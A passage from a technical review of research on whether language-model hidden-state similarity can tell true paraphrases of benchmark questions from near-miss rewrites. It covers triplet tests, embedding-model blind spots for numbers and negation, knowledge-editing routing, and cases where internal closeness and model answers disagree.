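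The use of 32 directions is also odd. Ten changed-meaning sentences can produce at most ten directions with a ratio above zero, so at least 22 of the 32 carry no information about changes of meaning. The extra directions seem to have done little harm, because swaps with 1, 10 and 32 directions gave nearly the same results. This suggests that a single direction per group produces most of the effect.

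A more serious problem is that the swaps differ in size. The method picks directions along which paraphrases lie close together, so exchanging components between paraphrases changes the state only slightly. In the two-number example, the change is 0.5 for a paraphrase and 2 for a sentence with changed meaning. A larger change to the state will usually have a larger effect, whatever the direction represents. Dasgupta and colleagues do not report swaps of equal size along random directions, which would show how much of the eightfold to tenfold difference comes from size alone. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that paraphrases stay close along certain directions than that those directions represent meaning.

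It's also unclear how well the shared component separates paraphrases from near-miss rewrites. The changed-meaning sentences in each test half were five near-miss rewrites and five off-topic questions, and the results appear to combine them. If half the donors had been off-topic and had moved the output as much as unrelated groups did, the average would have been at least about 0.49. It was 0.34 to 0.43, so near-miss rewrites may account for much of the effect. An evaluator would still want a separate figure for them, because a change of topic, such as from France to South American rivers, is obvious from the text alone.

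Swapping the rest of the state between paraphrases affected the output about three times as much as swapping the shared component. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the rest of the state still holds some meaning, but that can't fully explain the result, because paraphrases have the same meaning. In all nine models, paraphrase donors moved the output slightly more than changed-meaning donors did. Differences in wording are a likelier cause. "Identify the language that serves as the official one in France" may well call for a different first word in reply than "What is the official language of France?" does. The low values for unrelated groups are harder to explain, since those sentences also differ in wording.

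Ordinary cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, including the part where wording matters as much as meaning. The swap results therefore support comparing only a carefully selected component. They provide no evidence about flips, because the experiment measures changes in next-token probabilities and doesn't score answers as right or wrong.

Selecting that component requires labelled sentences for every item. An evaluator would need about ten confirmed paraphrases of the lamp problem and ten versions with changed meaning before judging one new rewording. That might be worthwhile for generating hundreds of rewordings of a few items, but a benchmark of 1,000 items would require about 20,000 labelled sentences. Directions that worked for many items would remove the need to label sentences for each one. Dasgupta and colleagues applied fixed directions to 200 ordinary web queries, but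 only to see whether they could tell the nine models' states apart.

The states were easy to tell apart. In a separate test on four model families, the model could be identified from the shared component with about 95% accuracy, so an evaluator would have to find the directions again for each model. The strength of the effect also depends on the model and the pooling method. At layer 3 of four models, changed-meaning swaps moved the output 3 to 66 times as much as paraphrase swaps.

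Such similarity also doesn't guarantee that two states are interchangeable. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a hidden state as a small number of active features out of many. The researchers trained one to produce similar features for the same problem in different languages. This raised CKA at nearly every layer, but when they swapped the shared features between languages, higher similarity did not consistently go with smaller changes in output.

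### Separating meaning from grammar by averaging

Two sentences can also have similar internal representations because they share a grammatical structure. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated the effects of grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They started with about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had a paraphrase with a different structure ("The rules must be followed with care") and an unrelated sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech ("We can barely see the stars").

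They estimated the part of the state that reflects meaning by translating each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish and averaging the hidden states of the six translations. What the translations have in common is mostly their meaning, since their words and grammar differ. To estimate the part that reflects grammar, they averaged the states of different sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. If x is a sentence's state and t is one of these averages, then

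x − (x · t / ‖t‖²) t

is the state with everything that points along t removed.

Their main measure compares how two sets of sentences are arranged. It finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and checks how close the counterparts of those two sentences are in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. When the researchers kept the tokens in order instead of averaging them, unrelated sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. A high score can therefore come from sentence structure alone, which near-miss rewrites usually keep.

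A second measure is closer to the check. For each sentence, it ranks all the paraphrases by centred cosine similarity and records how often the correct one is in the top three. Guessing would succeed less than once in 500 attempts. The best layer in each of three models gave these success rates:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original states | 85% | 91% | 55% |
| After removing the sentence's meaning average | 66% | 66% | 42% |
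| After removing another sentence's meaning average | 83% | 88% | 53% |
| After removing the sentence's grammar average | 90% | 92% | 64% |

Removing the correct meaning average hurt much more than removing a random one. That average comes entirely from translations, including three in languages that share little vocabulary with English (Arabic, Chinese and Turkish), so shared words can't easily explain the whole drop. This is probably the clearest evidence that paraphrases share something inside the model beyond vocabulary. Shared words may still explain part of the 66% that remained, since a paraphrase could keep up to 65% of the original's words. Other studies disagree about how much word overlap contributes and at what depth in the model.

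Removing the grammar average improved the matching, most of all in Gemma. An evaluator could repeat this step without labelling any paraphrases, because it needs only other sentences with the same structure. Such sentences are easy to write for a ten-word statement but not for a benchmark question several sentences long. The benefit also depends on the measure, since removing the grammar average made paraphrases look less similar on the nearest-neighbour score, especially in the central layers.

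These matching rates are still far too low for a working check. The wrong candidates were paraphrases of other sentences, so the test did not measure whether a model can distinguish "The rules must be followed with care" from a similar sentence with a different meaning, such as "The rules must be changed with care". Even with these easy alternatives, the correct paraphrase ranked outside the top three for 15% of the sentences in DeepSeek-V3 and 45% in Gemma.

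Together, the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's state. The rest may include meaning and grammar that averaging doesn't capture, along with other kinds of information, and a cosine similarity between whole states is computed on all of it. Acevedo and colleagues did not alter states while the model was generating text, so their results don't show whether the model uses the meaning average to produce its answers.

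### Using internal agreement to choose answers

If paraphrases share an internal state, making that state more stable might also make the answers more stable. Malarkkan (2026), in *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models*, reports a method that reduced the variance of hidden states during reasoning by up to 50% and raised the consistency of answers under paraphrase by about 10%, while preserving accuracy.

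Internal agreement can also help to pick the right answer. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to generate several responses to the same question and take the most frequent answer. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, add a second criterion, the similarity of the hidden states behind each answer. They record the state just before the model gives its final choice and score each answer a as

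V(a) = λ · C(a) + (1 − λ) · F(a)

Here C(a) is the average cosine similarity between the states of all responses that chose a, F(a) is the share of responses that chose it, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose 12 responses split evenly between B and D, with an average similarity of 0.9 for B and 0.7 for D. With λ = 0.4, B scores 0.66 and D scores 0.58, so B wins the tie because its similarity is higher. If seven responses chose D and five chose B, with the same similarities, D would win by 0.63 to 0.61, so at these values the difference in similarity is too small to overturn even a narrow majority.

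Jiang and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using half of each benchmark to choose λ and the layer. On the other half, average accuracy was 0.76 to 1.84 percentage points higher than with majority voting, depending on the model. Using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw states gave gains of 0.89 to 1.73 points. These figures cover only the questions on which a model's responses disagreed, since the methods can't differ on the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gain, responses disagreed on somewhat under half of the questions, so its improvement over a whole benchmark would be roughly 0.8 points.

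Much of this gain is available without hidden states. Using a separate model to judge whether the written responses supported each other raised accuracy by 0.55 to 1.07 points. The raw hidden states did better in all four models, but by only 0.05 points in the smallest model.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about paraphrases than it first appears. Jiang and colleagues describe their prompts as rephrasings, but they changed only the instructions around the question and answer options, for example from "Briefly justify your reasoning process" to "Provide short explanations of your thinking steps". Random sampling also accounted for some of the variation between responses.

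They also tested whether internal agreement goes with coherent reasoning, by asking DeepSeek-R1 which of two groups of responses was more coherent. DeepSeek-R1 picked the group with the more similar raw states 45% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When similarity was measured with sparse autoencoder features, it picked the more similar group 82% to 99% of the time. Raw cosine similarity may therefore be a poor measure of shared reasoning, even though it helped with accuracy about as much as the sparse features did.

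Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is reliably wrong can also have very similar internal states behind its wrong answer. Their method would then favour that answer.

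## Tests that set paraphrases against misleading word overlap

A triplet test measures how often a model's hidden states place a paraphrase closer to the original than a near-miss rewrite. Each triplet has an original, a paraphrase in different words and a near-miss rewrite in similar words. Neither Dasgupta and colleagues nor Acevedo and colleagues report this rate. In a 2026 study, researchers gave about 130,000 triplets to six models and recorded how often the models passed at each depth.

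### The pass rule

The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact contains short factual prompts for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and SugarCrepe++ contains captions of photographs. Here is one triplet from each:

| | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Justin Fleming was originally from" | "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." |
| Paraphrase | "Justin Fleming was native to" | "The building contains the parked motorcycle." |
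| Near-miss | "Andrew Durante is originally from" | "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building." |

In the motorcycle triplet, the near-miss shares seven of the original's eight words and the paraphrase shares three. The CounterFact triplet is much less misleading, because the paraphrase shares three of five words and the near-miss shares two. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) measured word overlap in 500 CounterFact triplets and found the same average for paraphrases and near-misses. The six-model study used the half of the near-misses whose wording was most like the original's, so its triplets were probably somewhat harder.

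The researchers pooled each text's hidden states into one vector and scaled it to length 1. The Euclidean distance d between two such vectors depends only on their cosine similarity, since d² = 2 − 2cos. For an original o, a paraphrase p and a near-miss n, the success rate at layer ℓ over N triplets is

SR_ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ d_ℓ(oᵢ, pᵢ) < min{ d_ℓ(oᵢ, nᵢ), d_ℓ(pᵢ, nᵢ) } ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the distances were random, each of the three pairs would be the closest equally often, so a model would pass a third of the time.

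This rule is stricter in one respect than the check an evaluator would run. The evaluator would only compare the original with the paraphrase and with the near-miss, but under this rule a model also fails if the paraphrase and the near-miss are the closest pair.

In another respect the triplet test is more lenient, because it doesn't require one threshold to work for every item. Suppose one item's paraphrase is 0.10 from the original and its near-miss is 0.15 away, while a second item's distances are 0.20 and 0.30. Both items could pass the triplet test, but a threshold loose enough to accept the second paraphrase would also accept the first near-miss. A high success rate on the triplet test is therefore necessary, or nearly so, for a reliable check, but it isn't sufficient.

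### Success rates by layer

Four of the six models were ordinary language models: Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, each before and after training to follow instructions. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were embedding models.

Word overlap caused errors throughout the models' depth. When the researchers averaged over tokens, the success rate often dipped at roughly 40% to 60% of a model's depth, then recovered and levelled off. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, that range would be about layers 11 to 17. Instruction tuning made little difference up to the middle of the network, but after that the success rate rose faster in the tuned models. On SugarCrepe++, failures remained common even in the upper layers.

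Using only the last token generally gave lower success rates, most clearly on CounterFact. This may be partly because of how the prompts end. The Justin Fleming original and its near-miss both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last token makes the near-miss look closer to the original. Most benchmark questions end in a question mark whatever their wording, which would remove this problem. Last-token results also depended more on the instructions in front of the prompt. Changing these instructions in Gemma barely altered the curve for averaged states (a correlation of 0.993 between versions) but altered the last-token curve more (0.78).

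Word overlap misled the model most often in the middle layers, where its hidden states held the weakest record of the words. The researchers measured this record by training a probe at each layer to identify a token from its hidden state. Performance on several standard tests of meaning, including classification and retrieval, also dipped at about this depth. The researchers suggest that models suppress the exact wording before they have fully organised the meaning. If so, the middle-layer errors may come less from vectors that encode the wording too strongly than from pooled vectors that summarise both words and meaning poorly.

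Rizwan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models with a simpler test, which checked only whether the near-miss was closer to the original than the paraphrase was. At layer 2, the near-miss was closer in 46% of triplets for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b. Errors increased in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the final layers.

The good results at layer 2 may reflect matching names rather than meaning, though. A model could pass many of the CounterFact triplets this way, because the paraphrase keeps the person's name and the near-miss changes it. Matching names would not help with the motorcycle captions, in which all the nouns stay the same.

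Comparing individual tokens instead of pooling them doesn't solve the problem either. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, matches each token's hidden state to the most similar one in the other text. For 500 news articles, the researchers compared the real summary with a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. The misleading text scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases.

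### Which changes of meaning models miss

The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the near-miss is about a different person or place, but did much worse on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or relation changed. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates for nine earlier embedding models under the same pass rule. A language model wrote the paraphrases for this dataset, and two experts corrected them. Four graduate students tried to pick the near-miss out of each triplet in a sample.

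| Change in the near-miss | Example | Embedding models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different object | on the wall → on the ceiling | 91–97% | 97% |
| Different attribute | open boxes → closed boxes | 74–87% | 98% |
| Different relation | inside → outside | 70–81% | 97% |
| Attributes swapped | brown water from a hydrant → water from a brown hydrant | 24–49% | 93% |
| Objects swapped | holds a spoon, looks at a cupcake → looks at a spoon, holds a cupcake | 16–47% | 97% |

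Four of the nine models passed fewer than a third of the triplets with swapped objects, which is worse than random distances would do. Their vectors contained information about the sentences, but they were usually closer for two sentences with the same words in a different order than for two paraphrases with different words.

Many test items depend on this kind of arrangement. The near-miss version of the lamp problem keeps the shop, the lamps and the numbers, but reverses which day had fewer sales. Replacing "lamps" with "chairs" throughout would be the kind of change these models detect best, yet the answer would still be 25. A similarity score could therefore fall more for a change that leaves the arithmetic alone than for one that turns subtraction into addition.

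The order of difficulty in the table doesn't always hold. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests learned directions in hidden states on one-word edits that change the meaning and on closely matched paraphrases. Its measure of separation was 2.26 to 4.02 when the predicate changed but only 0.65 to 1.15 when an entity changed. A method that detects one kind of small meaning change may therefore miss another.

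Numbers are a particular concern for mathematical items. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was nearly perfect when the person or place changed in CounterFact, but it scored 53.7% on the basic version of the number test with whole numbers up to 999.

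This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the vectors have to reflect which number satisfies the condition. The result doesn't prove that 20% and 5% get the same vector. But *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 embedding models, the similarity between numbers followed their written form more closely than their value. Such a score could rate 200 and 900 as more similar than 199 and 200, and could make a harmless change from "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes" look larger than a harmful change of one digit.

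A negation can be just as easy to miss. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the embedding model SONAR. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. This is a single pair, and *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some embedding models could tell inserted negations from harmless filler words while others couldn't.

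Embedding models are trained specifically to capture similarity of meaning, so their failures suggest that a check on ordinary hidden states could fail too. But these failures don't show whether the model under test represents a difference in a number or a "not". Directions that separate meaning from wording may reflect the difference even if the cosine similarity of the whole vectors barely changes.

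### The case for semantic locality

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*. Their system, RILKE, updates a model's knowledge with small add-on modules. It compares the last-token hidden state of each new question with those of stored questions and activates the module for the nearest one. This works only if the hidden state of a paraphrase stays closer to that of the original than the hidden state of an unrelated question does, a property they call semantic locality.

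They also tested this property with misleading wording, using a dataset of questions about facts on people and other subjects. For each question, they chose as a distractor the different question with the most similar wording. The distractors shared more wording with the original questions than the paraphrases did (0.61 versus 0.51, where 1 means identical wording). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paraphrases' internal representations were still clearly closer to those of the originals.

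In the paper's printed example, the original question is about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in the fashion industry, and the distractor is about William Watson's achievements in medicine. The distractor had a higher word overlap with the original than the paraphrase did (0.60 versus 0.35), but a lower cosine similarity (0.93 versus 0.98).

The distractor changes both the person and the field, so a model can reject it without noticing any fine detail. Word overlap also made the distractor only mildly misleading. By the same measure, which uses the longest sequence of words two texts share in order, the motorcycle near-miss scores about 0.88 and its paraphrase about 0.14. The conclusions probably differ mainly because Liu and colleagues chose distractors from existing questions, whereas the SugarCrepe++ near-misses are deliberate edits of the original.

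Other differences may also matter. CounterFact near-misses also change the subject, and last-token states performed poorly on them. But those near-misses usually keep the rest of the question the same, and the prompts end in different words, while the questions about Bae Geu-rin and William Watson both end in a question mark. Neither study tested both kinds of distractor on one model with the same layer and pooling, which would show how much each difference contributes.

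RILKE's errors suggest that word overlap still affects which module it chooses. In a test with 1,000 stored facts, it sent more than 93% of paraphrases to the right module. However, it misrouted "What does the evidence suggest about Žarko Petan's profession?", a paraphrase of a question about Petan's occupation, to a group of questions about evidence, including one about where Vera Dua was born. With 15,000 stored facts from another dataset, it selected the right one only 51% of the time. A close competitor is more likely when there are more stored facts, so semantic locality seems to hold well against a few distant alternatives but less well against many similar ones.

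### Choosing a layer and a threshold

These results differ on which layer is best. RILKE worked best with layers near the middle, but the six-model study found its overlap errors concentrated there, and Rizwan and colleagues preferred layer 2. The studies had different purposes, and RILKE's performance depends partly on how well a module can change the model's answer from a given layer, which is irrelevant to a paraphrase check.

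Acevedo and colleagues found strong matches in the central layers, but their test had no near-misses, so it doesn't settle which layer to use. If an evaluator has no labelled pairs yet, averaged states from a late layer, though not necessarily the last, are a more sensible starting point than those from a central layer. The final choice should depend on how well a layer performs on near-misses that contain the faults the evaluator wants to catch.

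The threshold needs the same kind of test. RILKE ignores a question if its cosine similarity to every stored question is 0.9 or less, a rule that excluded more than 98% of 5,000 unrelated questions from MMLU. But the William Watson distractor, at 0.93, would pass. This often does no harm in RILKE because the correct stored question is usually closer still. A paraphrase check has only one original to compare with, so it would accept the distractor. An evaluator who sets the threshold using unrelated questions will therefore probably accept many false paraphrases, especially rewordings that change a single number or relation.

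Making the threshold stricter causes false rejections. GRACE, an earlier editing system that Rizwan and colleagues tested on CounterFact, used a very strict distance limit. With Llama-2-7b, it correctly left 99.7% of near-misses alone but recognised only 0.2% of paraphrases. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites that keep the meaning sometimes shift a model's internal geometry more than edits that change the meaning. In those cases, any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the near-miss.

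Rizwan and colleagues found that new paraphrases tended to be farther from the original than those in their training data, and new near-misses tended to be closer. Both shifts make errors more likely on new pairs.

Their remedy was to train a small network that transforms the hidden states before the comparison. For a pair at distance d after the transformation, the training loss is

- ½d² if the second text is a paraphrase
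- ½[max(0, m − d)]² if it is a near-miss

The first term pulls paraphrases closer, and the second pushes near-misses away until they are at least a margin m from the original. The near-miss was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in some of the 500 held-out triplets, but that share fell from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% for GPT2-XL and from 11% to zero for Llama-2-7b.

Rizwan and colleagues then used the transformed states and set a separate threshold for each stored fact, equal to the distance of its farthest training paraphrase plus a small allowance. With 2,000 facts in Llama-2-7b, the results correspond to a false acceptance rate of about 13% and a false rejection rate of about 9%. When they trained the network on other facts, false acceptance stayed at about 13% but false rejection rose to 18%.

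These figures are among the closest available to error rates for a check on hidden states, but they could be too high or too low for benchmark items. Each near-miss could wrongly match any of 2,000 stored facts, which raises false acceptance compared with a check against one original. On the other hand, CounterFact near-misses change the subject of the question, so a network trained on them gets no examples with a changed quantity or a missing "not".

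## When internal closeness and the model's answers disagree

A model can answer two wordings differently even when their hidden states are close, and can answer them the same way when the hidden states are far apart. So even a similarity score that separated every paraphrase from every near-miss rewrite would not show whether the model answers both wordings the same way.

### One word with two meanings

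Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the hidden states of words like "bank" in pairs of sentences that use different meanings, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". These sentences aren't paraphrases, so the study is relevant to false acceptance. If a score differs little between a riverbank and a financial bank, a check based on it may also accept a rewording that changes the question's meaning.

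The three models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each processed about 160 pairs with unrelated meanings and about 90 in which a word has gained a newer, related meaning, such as "mouse". At every layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the word's two states, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They also used the logit lens to read off next-token predictions and compared these by KL divergence. The unrelated meanings gave these results:

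| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small, KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

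Some KL values in the larger models were infinite, so the table gives their ranks from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). "Late" means the last 3 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the last 11 of Llama's 28 and the last 15 of Qwen's 64.

In all three models, the two states move apart up to the middle layers and then partly come back together, while the predictions keep diverging. Scott and colleagues' averages don't quite support their conclusion that the predictions differ most where the states are closest, because the late states are no closer than the early ones in any of the models. In the two larger models, the late states also aren't close in absolute terms. A distance of 0.48 is a cosine similarity of 0.52, which would fail a threshold such as 0.9.

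A control experiment is more worrying for a paraphrase check. It compared a word's states in Llama across two sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as "The lawyer questioned the witness" and "The witness questioned the lawyer". The median distance in late layers was only 0.19, even though most of these reorderings change the sentence's meaning, as the near-miss lamp problem does. The word keeps its meaning in both sentences, so vectors for the whole sentences might differ more, but embedding models often give such pairs similar vectors too.

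The design also has a weakness that Scott and colleagues don't discuss. In these models, the state of "bank" doesn't depend on any words after it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the only earlier word is "The", which doesn't indicate a river. Part of the measured difference must therefore come from how the sentences begin. At least two of the pairs are identical up to and including the ambiguous word. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", for example, the two states of "pen" must be the same at every layer.

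To test whether the late states still determine the output, the researchers copied the word's state from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The overlap was 23% to 34% for early layers, 66% to 79% for middle layers and 95% to 97% for late ones. So the late states still carry the difference, even though they have moved closer together. This is almost inevitable near the output, since the model predicts the next token using only the word's state after the last layer.

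The mismatch between distance and predictions was greater when the researchers erased the states at a single layer in Llama. The erasure reduced the distance between the two senses in later layers by only 4% to 14%, but it removed at least 95% of the difference in predictions. In GPT-2 and Qwen, erasing the states at an early layer removed nearly all of both. The researchers found no clear reason for this difference between the models.

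Scott and colleagues suggest taking similarity scores from middle layers, where the two senses are furthest apart. But in the triplet tests, word overlap caused the most errors in those layers. An evaluator who pools representations across whole texts has more reason to trust the triplet tests, which did the same, than Scott and colleagues' study, which followed one word.

### How a small difference can decide the answer

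A toy model with two-number hidden states is enough to show how close states can give different answers. Suppose it has to choose between "25" and "55" for the lamp problem. It multiplies its last hidden state h by a readout vector w = (0, 4) to get a score s = w · h, and the probability of "25" is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If one wording gives the state (10, 0.5), the score is 2 and "25" has a probability of 0.88. If another gives (10, −0.5), the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The answer has changed, yet the cosine similarity of the two states is

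(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) ≈ 0.995

The cosine depends almost entirely on the first number, but the readout doesn't use that number and multiplies the second by four.

Centring on (10, 0) would expose the difference here, but real wordings also vary in ways that centring doesn't remove.

The same arithmetic gives the one guarantee that closeness can offer. If a rewording moves the state by Δ, the score changes by w · Δ, which can't be larger than ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖. The answer therefore can't flip unless

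‖Δ‖ ≥ |s| / ‖w‖

For the first wording, that minimum is 2/4 = 0.5. If the original score were only 0.2, a probability of 55%, a move of 0.05 could be enough to flip the answer. A threshold that ruled out flips would therefore have to differ for every item and be very strict when the model is undecided. This fits BenchDrift, where models lost more of their least confident correct answers.

The guarantee isn't much use in practice. It applies only to the last layer and the next token, and real models rescale the state before the readout. An evaluator who can compute s for both wordings already has both answers and can compare them directly.

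### Differences that grow while the model writes

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A slight difference at the end of the prompt can change one early word of that reasoning, and the model then continues from the changed text.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this without changing the wording. Servers usually process prompts in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Khatri ran film reviews, text messages and factual questions through three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in batches of 4, 8 and 16.

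In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt by about 1% of the vector's length. The raw cosine similarity stayed above 0.9999, and CKA between the runs was at least 0.995. Even so, the first generated token differed for 2.1% of the texts. At the twentieth token, the runs differed for 25% of the texts, and median CKA had fallen to 0.64. With 32-bit numbers, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model diverged.

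The cause is near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when the top probabilities are close, a tiny change in the scores can change the chosen token. Decisions with a wider margin are much more stable. Khatri also trained simple classifiers on the prompt's hidden states to recognise spam or review sentiment, and the same change of batch size altered only 0.14% of their classifications.

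Longer answers give more chances for a near-tie. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which reasoning models ran the same problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9%, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens.

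Rewording a prompt normally changes the hidden states much more than rounding does, so the written reasoning will nearly always diverge. The final answers can still match, since there are many ways to write out 40 − 15. The similarity of the states at the end of the prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the answers will agree.

Some of the answer flips in studies like BenchDrift could be due to rounding, because a model running in 16-bit arithmetic may answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the original wording several times in different batches and comparing that flip rate with the rate after rewording.

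### Two cases with real rewordings

Ambiguous words and rounding errors are both some way from paraphrase. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used actual rewordings. He gave Llama-3.2-3B a list that repeats "apple" ten times and asked for the count in five ways. At layer 26 of 28, he used the logit lens to see which number the model favoured before and after that layer:

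| Phrasing | Entering layer 26 | Leaving layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears in this list | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear in the following list | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" in this sequence | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Count "apple" in the list | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first two phrasings have the same meaning, and the model favours 10 for both at layer 26. A check that compared the favoured answers at this layer would correctly accept the pair, even though the model's final answers are 14 for one and 10 for the other. The "how many" and "tally" phrasings show the reverse. The model favours 10 for one and 8 for the other at layer 26 but answers both correctly in the end, so the same check would reject a good paraphrase.

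Layer 26's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, pushed towards 14 under both of the first two phrasings, with strengths of 1.75 and 1.06. The block therefore doesn't seem to explain the wrong answer, and Venkatesh concludes that the difference between the phrasings arises earlier in the network. If so, the difference was already in the hidden state at layer 26, though it didn't show in the favoured number. Adding only commas between the apples also corrected the answer.

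The experiment has only one prompt per phrasing, and Venkatesh doesn't report how similar the full hidden states were. He also trained probes that recovered the count almost perfectly from hidden states, which he takes as evidence that the model represents the right number but fails to use it. But in these prompts, longer lists always make the text longer, so the probes could have been detecting length instead of the count.

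Paraphrases can also be written to make a model fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such paraphrases of factual questions. It earned a reward when a language-model judge found the meaning unchanged and Qwen2.5-3B answered the paraphrase wrongly. On one set of questions that Qwen2.5-3B had originally answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer 40% of the time. For GPT-5 the figure was 10%.

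For three of these failures, the researchers traced the model's preference through the layers with the logit lens. At each layer they computed

log p(first token of the right answer) − log p(first token of the wrong answer)

for the original and for the paraphrase. The two values stayed fairly similar through the early and middle layers. In the late layers they separated. For one question, the original wording moved the model towards the correct "Greek", while one paraphrase moved it towards "film" and another towards "English".

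If this pattern is common, comparing representations at a middle layer would miss the shift that produces the error. Three examples are too few to show how common it is, and Yu and colleagues present them as diagnostic evidence, not proof of a cause. The early agreement may also mean little, because the logit lens often shows no clear preference between two answers that early in the network.

Some of the failures may be due to faulty paraphrases. When people checked paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions, they accepted 83%. The rest are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary set, because the training rewards any rewording that gets past the judge and produces an answer marked wrong, and a subtle change of meaning can do both.

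Yu and colleagues also measured distances between hidden states at layer 18 of 36, first for the questions alone and then with the model's answers added. Adding the answers tended to increase the distance for paraphrases that caused errors and to reduce it, or leave it about the same, for the others. But in the failing cases the answers themselves differed, which made the texts less alike anyway. Evaluators also can't use the distance with answers added to screen paraphrases before the model has answered them.

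### The same answer from different states

In the lamp example, very different states can also produce the same answer. The states (10, 0.5) and (−10, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of −0.995, but both give "25" a probability of 0.88.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, looked for this in models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the images and left the wording alone. Most of their results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about roughly 14,000 images. They measured how far each change moved the state behind the model's answer, as a share of the average distance between unrelated images:

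| Change to the image | Movement of the state | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting it slightly | 4% | 6% |
| Rotating it | 9% | 12% |
| Adding text that names an answer | 78% | 19% |

The added text moved the model's internal state an average of 78% of the way to that of an unrelated image, yet the model kept its answer about 81% of the time. The average includes images where the answer changed, but those probably don't account for the result. Even if the state had moved all the way in every one of those cases, the remaining cases would still average about 72%.

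Two other features weaken the case. The state is an average over the tokens of a freely written answer, so it also changes when the model words the same answer differently. The added text names an option that the model had not chosen, which makes it more like a misleading hint than a paraphrase. A model that processes the hint but doesn't follow it should have a different internal state and the same answer.

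Shifting or rotating an image is closer to paraphrasing, since the picture still shows the same things. These edits changed the model's internal state very little, but they changed 6% to 12% of its answers. Wani and colleagues emphasise large internal changes that leave answers stable, but the small changes may matter more to an evaluator, because a check based on internal closeness would accept nearly all such pairs.

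### Behaviour and hidden states on average

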